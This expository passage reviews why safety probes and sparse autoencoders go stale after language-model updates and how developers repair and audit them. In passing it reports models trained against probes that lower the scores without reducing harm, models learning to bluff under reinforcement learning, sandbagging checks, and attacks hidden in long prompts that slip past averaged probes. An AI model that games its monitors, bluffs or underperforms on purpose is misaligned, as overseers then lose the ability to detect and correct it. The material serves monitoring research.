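After a model is updated, an old probe can fail even if the model still represents the property the probe was trained to detect. Researchers have therefore tried to repair old tools, or move them to another model, rather than build new ones. The methods differ mainly in what a developer needs to apply them after the weights change.

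| Method | What it needs after the weights change |
|---|---|
| Keep the old probe | Nothing |
| Attach the probe to a saved copy of the old model | The old weights, for every text it checks |
| Relative representations | Nothing after an update, or unlabelled example inputs for a different model |
| Realignment and stitching | Unlabelled text run through both models |
| New threshold or small correction | A few labelled prompts |
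| New probe | A full set of labelled prompts |

Whatever the method, developers also need some labelled prompts to check the result, because a badly repaired probe still returns scores.

### Methods that need no new data

Keeping the old probe is often good enough after quantization, and sometimes after fine-tuning. A developer who expects larger changes can save a copy of the old model and run the probe on it. The probe won't go stale, because the copy's weights stay the same. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to discourage reasoning steps that are only for show. The model in training writes its reasoning, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text, and a probe on the copy scores each step. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same arrangement to score tasks that a model writes.

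The copy, like Goodfire's sidecar for Rakuten, can't reveal the current model's own state. Every text also needs an extra pass through a full-sized model. The probe may still lose accuracy if the current model starts to write text unlike the probe's training data.

### Realigning the activations

Duan tested a repair that needs unlabelled prompts and both versions of the model. Running the same prompts through both versions gives two activations for each prompt, a from the old model and a′ from the new one. Duan then fits a matrix A that brings Aa′ as close as possible to a, and the old probe computes θ·(Aa′) instead of θ·a′.

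Suppose an update rotates a two-dimensional activation space by a quarter turn, so that (3, 0) becomes (0, 3) and (0, 1) becomes (−1, 0). These two pairs are enough to work out that A must be a quarter turn back, without labels for which prompts contained an e-mail address. Since θ·(Aa′) equals (Aᵀθ)·a′, the repaired monitor is a linear probe with a new direction, Aᵀθ, and takes no more compute to run than the old one. The same A works for every other probe at that layer.

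Duan tested realignment in 216 cases, each consisting of one probe after one model update. In 105 of them, the probe was not stale enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the probe in all of the other 111, of which 51 involved probes for personal data, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high stakes and 9 for refusal.

A probe counted as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUC or its AUC rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.85 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71, with less than a third of the loss recovered. The results were much better. The updates had lowered the AUC of personal-data probes by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Harmfulness probes recovered to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. Duan reports the best label-free result in each case, so these figures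 are slightly optimistic if the choice between maps depended on the test labels.

Duan used different prompts for fitting the maps and for testing, and ran two controls. One replaced A with a random rotation. The other shuffled the pairs, matching the old activation for one prompt with the new activation for another. Both controls left the probes much worse than no repair, so the improvement must come from comparing the two models on the same prompts.

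*Train the Model, Not the Reader* also reports successful realignment in small models. Old probes' accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 more training steps, and probes moved between models with different random starting weights didn't work at all. An affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector), fitted to about 7,000 unlabelled pairs, restored normal accuracy in all nine cases. Maps that could change the activations in only one or four dimensions recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

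Duan graded the repairs by AUC, which doesn't measure whether a monitor's old threshold would still work. An affine map fitted by least squares corrects any shift in the average score, at least on text like the text used to fit it. But least-squares predictions vary less than the values they predict. If the map explains 80% of the variance in a probe's old scores, the repaired scores have about 89% of their old standard deviation. A threshold that used to flag 1% of harmless prompts would then flag about 0.5% of them, and it would miss more harmful prompts. A developer should therefore reset the threshold after realignment.

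Realignment requires the old weights, or at least the old model's saved activations on a set of prompts. If the developer also has the original labelled prompts, training a new probe is hardly more work, since it takes one pass of those prompts through the new model. Realignment is more useful when the labelled data is no longer available, perhaps because it contained users' personal details, or when one map can repair many probes.

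### Angles to a fixed set of examples

Realignment needs a new map after every update. Relative representations instead change what the probe reads. The developer chooses a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors, and gives the probe the angles between the current activation and the anchors' activations. Bakker and Louizos tested this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. If h(x) is the activation for input x, and x₁ to x_k are the anchors, the probe reads the list

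r(x) = [∠(h(x), h(x₁)), …, ∠(h(x), h(x_k))]

where ∠(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)) is the angle between two vectors.

Suppose a prompt has the activation (4, 3) and two anchors have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosines of the angles between the prompt and the anchors are 0.8 and 0.6. A quarter turn moves the prompt to (−3, 4) and the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The cosines are still 0.8 and 0.6, so a probe that reads the angles gives the same score. A probe that reads the first coordinate returns −3 instead of 4.

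Scaling all activations by the same factor doesn't change the angles either, but stretching them in one direction does. If an update doubles only the horizontal coordinate, the prompt moves to (8, 3), and its angle to the first anchor falls from 36.9° to 20.6°. Real updates do some stretching and shifting, so using angles can't remove all of the drift.

#### Results after fine-tuning

Bakker and Louizos trained probes to separate safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, using two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on either 256 or 512 examples to refuse harmful requests. One version of the anchored probe measured angles between activations at a single layer. The other joined the activations from six layers into one vector before measuring angles. The table gives the average change in AUC. "Old" means the anchors' activations came from the original model,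 and "new" means the researchers re-encoded the anchors with the fine-tuned model.

| Model, update, examples | Ordinary probe | Six layers, old | Six layers, new | One layer, old | One layer, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, QLoRA, 256 | −0.093 | −0.042 | −0.034 | −0.074 | −0.068 |
| 3B, QLoRA, 512 | −0.098 | −0.033 | −0.058 | −0.071 | −0.076 |
| 3B, LoRA, 256 | −0.097 | −0.033 | −0.032 | −0.068 | −0.040 |
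| 3B, LoRA, 512 | −0.080 | −0.036 | −0.065 | −0.040 | −0.026 |
| 7B, QLoRA, 256 | −0.048 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.067 | −0.034 |
| 7B, QLoRA, 512 | −0.058 | −0.012 | −0.015 | −0.075 | −0.044 |
| 7B, LoRA, 256 | −0.081 | −0.003 | −0.004 | −0.130 | −0.067 |
| 7B, LoRA, 512 | −0.051 | −0.004 | −0.009 | −0.065 | −0.033 |

The six-layer probes lost the least AUC in almost every case, and they usually did better with the old anchor activations. A developer can therefore compute the anchor activations once and reuse them after an update without refitting anything.

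The rotation argument predicts a different result. In the example, the angles stayed the same because the anchors turned together with the prompt. If only the prompt had turned, its angle to the first anchor would have changed from 36.9° to 126.9°. Re-encoding should therefore help, and for single-layer probes it did in seven of the eight cases, roughly halving the loss on the larger model. Something else must explain much of the six-layer probes' stability. Joining six layers may make a probe less sensitive to damage at any one of them. An ordinary probe on the same six layers would have been a useful comparison, but the ordinary probes each read one layer, and the table shows their average.

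The six-layer probe's advantage on the smaller model may also be partly an effect of AUC being compressed near 1. That probe started at an AUC of 0.993, while the single-layer probes averaged 0.938. If we convert AUC to d as before and use the old anchors, both lost a little over a quarter of the separation between the classes after the LoRA update with 256 examples. On the larger model, the advantage holds by either measure, with losses of about 6% for the six-layer probe and 48% for the single-layer probes.

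The formula also matters. When Bakker and Louizos gave the probes cosines instead of angles, the six-layer probes on the 3-billion-parameter model lost 0.06 to 0.08 AUC rather than 0.03 to 0.04.

### Moving a probe to a different model

The number of angles depends only on the number of anchors, so an anchored probe can also run on a model with a different number of layers or a residual stream of a different width. For these tests, Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers and used 300 or 600 anchors. The new model has to process the anchors once, but its activations don't need labels. When there were probes from several source models, the researchers chose the one that worked best on the other source models.

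The researchers measured the transferred probe's advantage over guessing as a share of the advantage of a probe trained on the new model. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, so if the probe trained on the new model has an AUC of 0.90 and the transferred one has 0.84, the transferred probe keeps 0.34/0.40, or 85%, of the advantage.

| What the probe predicts | Share of above-chance AUC kept |
|---|---|
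| The option a model will choose in a trivia question | 99.1% |
| The correct option in a trivia question | 90.7% |
| Whether a maths solution will turn out to be right | 88.1% |
| Whether a response is unsafe | 85.0% |

Matching dimensions aren't enough for a probe to transfer between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and the same width, yet ordinary probes moved between them performed at chance. A difference in size didn't always prevent transfer. On one trivia dataset, a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer in the opposite direction was close to chance.

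The transferred probes perform less well at the thresholds that monitors use than their averages suggest. At a false-positive rate of 10%, they identified 39% of correct maths solutions, while anchored probes trained on the same model identified 49%.

Some transfers failed completely. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the transferred maths probes had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.53. New probes trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the information was there, but in a form that the old probes couldn't use. This may be partly because GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLP parameters. That design can't be a general obstacle, because trivia probes transferred well to the same model. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that people often answer wrongly, Llama-3.2-3B's own probe worked well, but every probe transferred from another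 model was near chance.

Safety probes also transferred poorly to some newer models. On the BeaverTails dataset, their AUC was 0.63 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 for GPT-OSS. These figures are very uncertain because only 1% to 5% of the newer models' responses were unsafe, or roughly 2 to 10 in a test set of 200. A developer could not have detected any of these failures from the probes' scores alone.

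A fitted map can also carry a probe between models. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B for five properties, including toxicity, jailbreak attempts and sentiment. It then used about 21,000 texts to fit linear maps linking that model to other Qwen models and to Mistral-7B, without using labels from the new models. The transferred probes had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.97. With maps limited to rotation, AUCs stayed below 0.75, so here too the models' activations differed by more than a rotation.

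These results look more dependable than those for anchored probes, but the tasks were different. Toxicity and sentiment are properties of the text that most capable models probably represent, but a maths solution's correctness depends on the model writing it. The map also needed tens of thousands of paired activations, while the anchored probes needed a few hundred anchors.

### Moving dictionaries and steering vectors

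Model stitching applies the same idea to whole SAEs. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted one affine map from a smaller model's activations to those of a larger model in the same family, and another in the reverse direction. The training loss also penalises any difference between an activation and the result of passing it through both maps.

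To use a small model's SAE on the large model, they convert the large model's activation down, run the SAE, and convert the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are affine, these steps combine into a single new SAE. If P↓ and P↑ are the matrices of the two maps, the new encoder and decoder are

E′ = EP↓ and D′ = P↑D

with matching changes to the constant vectors. Latent 500 in the old SAE becomes latent 500 in the new one, so a developer can carry its label over and check it there.

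The transferred SAEs were worse than SAEs trained on the large model. In the transfer from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, the unexplained share of variance rose from 21% to 42%. One reason is that the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions in the small model and 3,584 in the large one, so the transferred SAE can't detect or reconstruct anything outside a 2,304-dimensional subspace. Updates that don't change the width avoid this problem, so stitching between two versions of one model should work better, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

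The transferred SAE was more practical as a starting point for training. An SAE moved from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M and then trained further explained about 90% of the variance with 30% to 50% less compute than one trained from random weights. This is similar to fine-tuning an old SAE after a model update, except that the model's width can change.

Chen and colleagues separated structural latents, such as one for the last comma in a list, from latents that depend on meaning, such as one for food. After transfer, structural latents mostly kept their effect on the model's predictions. Latents for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. This is inconvenient because these are usually the latents whose labels people care about.

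The same maps can move a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Vectors that make Gemma-2-2B answer in another language also worked in Gemma-2-9B, but only for some languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on ordinary web text and only between models with the same tokenizer, so their results don't show how well stitching would work for chat-formatted prompts or across model families.

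*PRISM* (a paper on tool-calling models, not the PRISM in the theory section) uses a similar method to move steering directions from a smaller model to a larger related model. It reduces each model's activations to their main directions of variation, fits a linear map between these, and converts the mapped steering directions back to the full activation space. The researchers fitted the map only on benign inputs. Such inputs are easy to collect, but they may contain little information about a direction that matters mostly for harmful ones.

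All these methods must pair layers from the two models. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) presents a method that learns the pairing along with the map between the models' activations, so that several layers in one model can correspond to several in the other. To steer a model that has no steering vector of its own, the method converts the model's activations into those of a second model, applies the second model's vector, and converts the resulting change back.

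### When a monitor needs labels

The next most demanding repair is to label a few prompts for the new model. Duan had planned to correct the probes' scores, fit small classifiers on a few labels, and retrain the probes fully if necessary, but realignment met the standard every time with less effort. Correcting the scores was very unlikely to meet the standard, because it normally leaves the AUC unchanged, but it would still be a sensible remedy for the false alarms that Shire and Kim found.

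In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, probes transferred without any labels from the new model often matched or beat new probes trained on 500 labels. Adjusting a transferred probe with 25 labels usually didn't improve it. This suggests that the first few labels are more useful for testing a transferred probe than for adjusting it.

Training a new probe is the most dependable option, provided the labels are still correct. A label that describes the prompt, such as "this prompt contains an address", stays correct when the model changes, but one that describes the model's own behaviour, such as whether its answer is wrong, may not. Retraining monitors that rely on the second kind is much more work, because the developer has to collect and label new answers after each update. The maths results suggest that these monitors may also be among the harder ones to transfer.

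### When training uses the probe's own score

The updates described so far did not involve the probe, but a developer can also train a model to lower a probe's score, hoping to reduce the behaviour the probe detects. This training may lower the score without reducing the behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways to handle the probe during such training: keeping it frozen, updating it after each training step, or replacing it after each step with a newly trained one. Updating or replacing the probe required no new labels because the researchers reused the same labelled examples.

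The harmfulness experiments used a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and an early Mistral chat model that had little safety training. A separate language model rated the responses to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1. With frozen probes, the models fully satisfied the training objective, but the harmfulness rating stayed above 0.40. With probes updated continuously as the model changed, the rating fell substantially, and scores on general benchmarks stayed close to their original level. Probes retrained from scratch had similar effects.

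Updating also improved honesty. Qwen3-14B's score on a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The harmfulness result is less satisfactory than it looks from the ratings, because the models rarely learned to refuse. They often reinterpreted the request as something innocent or produced disrupted text.

The directions of the updated probes turned by up to about 90° in the harmfulness experiments, which lasted 50 training steps. New linear probes trained on the finished models could still detect both properties, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness (0.88 and 0.89 before training) and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 before training). New probes also worked on the models trained against frozen probes. In the runs with repeated retraining, though, harmfulness became harder to detect in some later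 layers.

The main test of these fresh probes used responses from existing datasets, not the fine-tuned models' own responses. It shows that the models still distinguish harmful from harmless text when they process it, but not that a monitor would catch their own harmful answers. The training was also short, and the researchers leave open what stronger optimisation would do. A developer who trains against a probe therefore shouldn't use that probe's score as evidence of success, and needs both a new probe and a direct test of the model's behaviour.

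### Drift in ordinary reinforcement learning

A probe can also go stale during reinforcement learning that doesn't use the probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) examined public checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model trained with a reward for writing correct code. The prompts assigned tasks to several names, added distracting text, and asked for one name's task. A probe had to identify that task from the model's activations.

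The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Since a realigned probe is also a linear probe, realignment would probably not have done much better than refitting. These results come from a single training run, not all of the data behind them is public, and another measurement in the same paper detected no trend in the refitted probe.

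In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), researchers rewarded models for answers that a program could verify, which in some runs taught them to bluff. They tracked a frozen probe for whether a problem's answer can be derived. In six runs of the harder version that ended in bluffing, the probe still had an AUC between 0.895 and 0.953, but its threshold of zero no longer worked. In ten such runs of the easier version, scores averaged between +22 and +27 for problems with a derivable answer and between +2 and +13 for problems without one, so the probe would have classified most of the second group as derivable too. As in Shire and Kim's tests, a new threshold would fix most of this.

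The underlying directions can drift more than these AUCs suggest. *Beyond Fixed Directions* reports an average cosine of about 0.45, or a turn of about 63°, between the directions for reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. In the simple model from the theory section, a turn of that size lowers an AUC of 0.983 to about 0.83.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has a clear example of feature drift, measured with a fixed SAE. The share of variance the SAE left unexplained rose only from 52.1% to 53.9% during the model's training, but the overlap between the latents active in the base model and those active in the trained model fell steadily, to a Jaccard similarity of 0.716. The SAE explained less than half of the variance even at the start, so it could have missed other changes. The changes it detected were largest near the output, about 4.6 times as large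 at layer 27 as at layers 6 and 13.

These studies use different models and measure different things, so they don't give a typical rate of drift. They do show that a developer can't assume a probe still works just because nobody trained the model against it.

### Why repair cannot reveal a new feature

Realignment recovers what the old model represented, so it can miss features the model learns during an update. Suppose the old activations vary in two directions and are always zero in a third. During an update, the model learns to detect a new kind of fraud and represents it along the third direction. A message whose old activation was (x, y, 0) now has the activation (x, y, w), where w is large if the message is fraudulent in this new way. If w is unrelated to x and y, the map that best predicts the old activations keeps the first two numbers and sets the third to zero. Every realigned probe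 then gives the same score whether or not the model has detected the fraud.

If the map A reproduced the old model's activations exactly (Aa′ = a), the realigned probe would give the same scores as the old probe on the old model, including the old model's mistakes. It would then provide no more information than a frozen copy of the old model with its original probe. A monitor of the model's own state, such as an impending refusal, would report what the old model was about to do, rather than the new one. In practice, a linear map is too simple to reproduce the old activations exactly, so some of the new model's state still affects the score.

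The other methods have related limits. An anchored probe gives each angle the weight that was useful for the old property, so a new feature can change the score, but the score doesn't show what caused the change. A stitched SAE has the same latents as the original, so a new feature can appear only as reconstruction error or as unexpected activity in latents with other labels. Even a new probe detects only what its labels describe, so nobody can train one for the new kind of fraud without labelled examples of it.

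The error left after realignment could at least show which prompts to investigate. If Aa′ is much further from a on some prompts than on others, the model probably processes those prompts differently from before. To find out what has changed, researchers would have to examine the prompts or fit a new SAE or a crosscoder that includes the updated model.

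## What developers and auditors do when a model is updated

Developers publish more about how they build monitors than about what happens to those monitors when the model changes. Outside auditors tend to limit their conclusions to named models or a date, so readers can at least tell which versions those conclusions cover.

### Probes in production at Google

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained them on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model the probes would monitor. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

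The researchers tested the probes on changes in the prompts, including longer texts, conversations with several turns, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The simplest design, a linear probe averaged over all tokens, missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed in long prompts, probably because averaging dilutes the signal. If a 50-token request scores 10 per token and the other 999,950 tokens score 0, the average is 0.0005. The researchers selected a design that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which in this example would still be 10. It missed 3% of the long attacks, even though they had trained it only on short prompts.

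The main text of Kramár and colleagues' paper does not discuss changes to the model's weights or whether Google refits the probes for each version. A model's name also does not always identify its weights. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper cites Google's announcement of an improved release with the same name.

A probe that takes the highest of many scores might be especially sensitive to an update. Suppose the windows in a harmless prompt have independent, normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of 100,000 such scores is about 4.4 on average. If an update raises the standard deviation to 1.1, the highest score rises to about 4.8, while the average score stays near 0. The old threshold could cause false alarms on long prompts but not on short ones, so a developer would need to test both.

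Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judges the text. In one arrangement, the probe sent about 8% of prompts. The developer can measure this share without labels, so a sudden change after an update would be a useful warning. But a change in what users ask could also change the share, and the share might not move much if the probe became less accurate.

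Most of the labels for these probes describe the prompts, so a developer could reuse them to refit the probes after an update. An exception is a set of disguised attacks that the researchers generated automatically. They checked that the model's responses to these were harmful, and they might have to repeat that check if a new version responded differently.

### Which checkpoint developers examined

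Developers' safety documents give some details about which snapshots of a model were used in behavioural tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's system card (the safety document published with a model) on a check for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Anthropic sampled 1,000 test transcripts from a mixture of snapshots that included two partly trained ones and the final one.

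Mixing transcripts from different snapshots helps auditors find problems that appear at any point in training, but it weakens the evidence about the final model. Suppose 250 of the transcripts came from the final snapshot and none of those 250 showed sandbagging. Auditors could then rule out, with 95% confidence, a sandbagging rate above about 1.2% in that snapshot. If they instead sampled 1,000 transcripts from the final snapshot and found no sandbagging, they could rule out a rate above 0.3%.

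Documents give less detail about internal analysis. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, mentions a "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models and refers readers to those models' system cards. It mentions this work when discussing experience with earlier models, so results from old weights form part of the case for trusting new ones. The discussion does not specify which checkpoints the researchers analysed or whether they retrained their tools for Mythos Preview.

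OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches, all of which study behaviour: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models in use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI also tracks signs of misalignment across reinforcement learning steps, which could show when a problem first appeared. Behavioural tests can go out of date too, because a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

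A developer may also change a model in response to test results. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports finding that the two models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and then adjusting their refusal boundaries. OpenAI does not say in the passage how it did this, but if it trained the models further, any probe fitted before the adjustment would need to be checked again before release.

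Outside researchers may soon be able to make such checks. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals and monitor training runs. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will get access to training checkpoints and publish two reports. An assessor with several checkpoints can fit a tool to one and test it, unchanged, on the next, which is impossible with access to the released model alone.

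### What it costs to relearn a tool

*Gemma Scope* (2024) introduced a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, which gives an idea of the resources a new dictionary requires. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists how much text Google used to train the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The sizes below are calculated from the number of weights, at 32 bits each. The probe is hypothetical, trained on 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens each.

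| Tool for one layer of Gemma-2-2B | Training text | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 200,000 tokens | 9 kilobytes |
| SAE with about 16,000 latents | 4 billion tokens | 0.3 gigabytes |
| SAE with about 524,000 latents | 8 billion tokens | 10 gigabytes |
| SAE with about 1 million latents | 16 billion tokens | 19 gigabytes |

Training even the smallest SAE took 20,000 times as much text as training the probe, and the largest SAE has more weights than the language model. Storing one layer's activations for 4 billion tokens at 16 bits per number would take about 18 terabytes. The alternative is to rerun the model whenever SAE training requires them. Google DeepMind published a successor, Gemma Scope 2, in 2025.

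*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports computing times for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. Most single-layer transcoders took about 3 hours to train on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor, and finding one circuit took about another 3 hours. The training runs and searches for good settings at one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 hours in total. After an update, a developer could probably reuse the old settings and avoid most of those 300 hours.

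A production probe can take far more computing resources to train and test than the one in the table. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. Training on long prompts took 22 times the resources of training on short ones, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. Their long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, so a test with only 200 of them would process about 180 million tokens. After an update, it would make sense to test the probe on short prompts first and run the long-prompt test only if it passes.

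### What an audit says about the next model

An auditor's measurement of a model's internals applies only to the weights the auditor measured. Other findings can extend to other models. If a model is not capable enough to do something dangerous, a weaker one presumably isn't either, and if a training process has repeatedly produced well-behaved models, the next model from a similar process will probably behave well too.

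The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic claim about "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". The claim concerned the risk of a model automating AI research, so including less capable models is reasonable. Results for a probe would not carry over in the same way, because a less capable model can represent the same property along a different direction. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic had earlier applied its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a specified scope.

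Arguments based on earlier models get weaker as the differences between models grow. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave less weight than before to its experience with earlier models because capabilities had increased more since Claude Opus 4.6 than between previous releases. It still counted that experience as some evidence, because the parts of development most relevant to alignment had changed less.

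Assurances about models can quickly go out of date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July and again uses experience with earlier models as one of its arguments. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October, 97 days after that cutoff. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the models' weights. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

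An argument based on limited capabilities weakens with each more capable model, even if the developer has changed nothing else, so the assurance should probably expire when such a model is trained. Two newer internal models finished training between August and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with the earlier Claude Mythos 5. These self-reports measure capability only roughly, but they are a good reason to reassess the newer models before applying the July conclusion to them.

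In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A report's date doesn't show how long its conclusions will remain true. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside four companies during a single month, and readers have to judge how much has changed since. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to set a confident limit on risk even a few months ahead, partly because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An auditor could make an assurance more useful by listing the changes that would invalidate it, such as further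 training, a new reward, or a higher score on a particular capability test.

#### Duties under EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep their technical documentation up to date. A company that modifies another company's model can become a provider itself. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

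Most fine-tuning falls far below that threshold. Fine-tuning a model on 10 million tokens, when the developer trained it on 15 trillion, takes less than a millionth of the original computing power. Yet Shire and Kim found that as few as 25 training steps could greatly increase a monitor's false alarms. The legal threshold is based on the amount of training, which is a poor guide to whether an old probe still works.

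### Models that learn while in use

An assurance about a fixed version of a model becomes harder to interpret if the weights change while people use the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety testing currently depends on freezing a model before evaluating and releasing it. Developers can still test this way when a model retrieves documents or remembers earlier chats, because these features add text to the prompt without changing the weights.

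The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. It could learn about hacking from legitimate discussions among security researchers. It might also refuse less often, because many users who object to a refusal have a good reason for their request. After six months, the original test results would describe an earlier version of the model. If developers tested more often and the model learned from those tests, it might learn to pass them without becoming safer.

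The essay considers a drift bound, which would require evaluators to test a model again once it had moved a certain distance from the version they tested. Choosing what to measure is difficult because a bound on the similarity of raw activations could miss changes that make a feature map inaccurate, as Chopra's results suggest. The essay also suggests logging what the model learns, separating the parts that learn from those that control safety, and certifying models continuously.

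The hope is that interpretability could make frequent checks practical. If researchers knew which 50 features implement refusal, they could check those features after every batch of updates. This might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes, as in Chhabra and colleagues' example of a corrupted GPT-2.

But a list of features can itself go out of date. In the chat model that Galichin and colleagues studied, someone who checked only the base model's list of latents for harmful requests could find all of them intact and still miss most of the latents that now mattered. According to the essay, researchers lack mature methods for tracking features as a model learns.

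*What are the real problems of continual learning?* is more optimistic about forgetting, because large pretrained models forget less than the small networks in older experiments, and a linear probe can often still read information about earlier tasks after performance on them falls. This is a reason to worry less that new learning will erase safety training. It is less reassuring in the coding example, where the model learns to refuse less because users reward it for doing so.

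A developer could also collect feedback continuously but update the weights in batches, testing each new snapshot before releasing it. Evaluators would again have a fixed version to test, but there could be a very large number of versions. A model updated daily would have 365 versions a year, compared with 12 for one updated monthly. If 1,000 customers each had their own adapter and updated it daily, there would be 365,000 versions a year.

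For now, separate updates are a more common problem than learning during deployment. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that learning during deployment had not yet reached frontier models at scale. Companies updated models such as Claude and ChatGPT in separate steps and disclosed little about how often. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* identifies expense and technical difficulty as obstacles to updating weights frequently or for each user individually.

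### A schedule for ten monitors

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model once a month without changing its architecture. Ten linear probes monitor it, each with a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Eight detect something in the prompt, such as personal data, and two detect the model's own behaviour, such as when it is about to give a wrong answer.

The developer keeps 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each of the eight prompt monitors, 500 labelled positives that were not used in training. After every update, each of the two behaviour monitors needs 1,000 newly labelled responses. Prompts average 200 tokens, or 400 with a response.

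| When | What to check | What to do if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before each monthly release | False-positive rate and recall of all ten monitors | Reset thresholds, and refit any probe whose recall has fallen by more than 5 percentage points |
| Every day | Whether the live monitors flag a few known positives | Find out whether the monitor is running |
| Every third release | Whether the test prompts resemble current traffic, and whether the SAE labels in use still fit | Replace old prompts, and correct labels or fine-tune the SAE |
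| When the base model changes | Every probe, label and circuit still in use | Fit new tools or test transferred ones |

The monthly checks process about 3.6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what Google used to train the smallest SAE in the earlier table. Most of the work is labelling. At one minute per response, labelling 2,000 responses for the two behaviour monitors takes 33 hours a month. If a language model labelled the responses and people checked a tenth of them, the checking would take a little over 3 hours.

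The developer resets a prompt monitor's threshold by choosing the new value on half of the harmless prompts and checking it on the other half. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate should flag about 50 of the 5,000 prompts in the second half, and more than 80 would suggest a mistake. The developer resets the behaviour monitors the same way, using the newly labelled responses, but 1,000 responses give a much less precise estimate of a 1% rate.

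After resetting the threshold, the developer measures the probe's recall and compares it with the recall measured when the probe was last fitted. Comparing it only with the previous month's recall could hide a slow decline. If recall fell by one percentage point a month, no monthly comparison would reach the 5-point limit, even though recall would be 12 points lower after a year.

For a monitor that catches 80% of its 500 positives, each measurement of recall has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the two measurements are independent, a 5-point difference between them is about two standard errors of that difference. The eight prompt monitors would therefore trigger about two unnecessary refits a year, which is acceptable because refitting a linear probe takes little compute. The number of necessary refits is harder to predict. Duan's results for LoRA suggest that about four in ten monitors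 could lose substantial accuracy after an update, while Shire and Kim's suggest that most would need only a new threshold.

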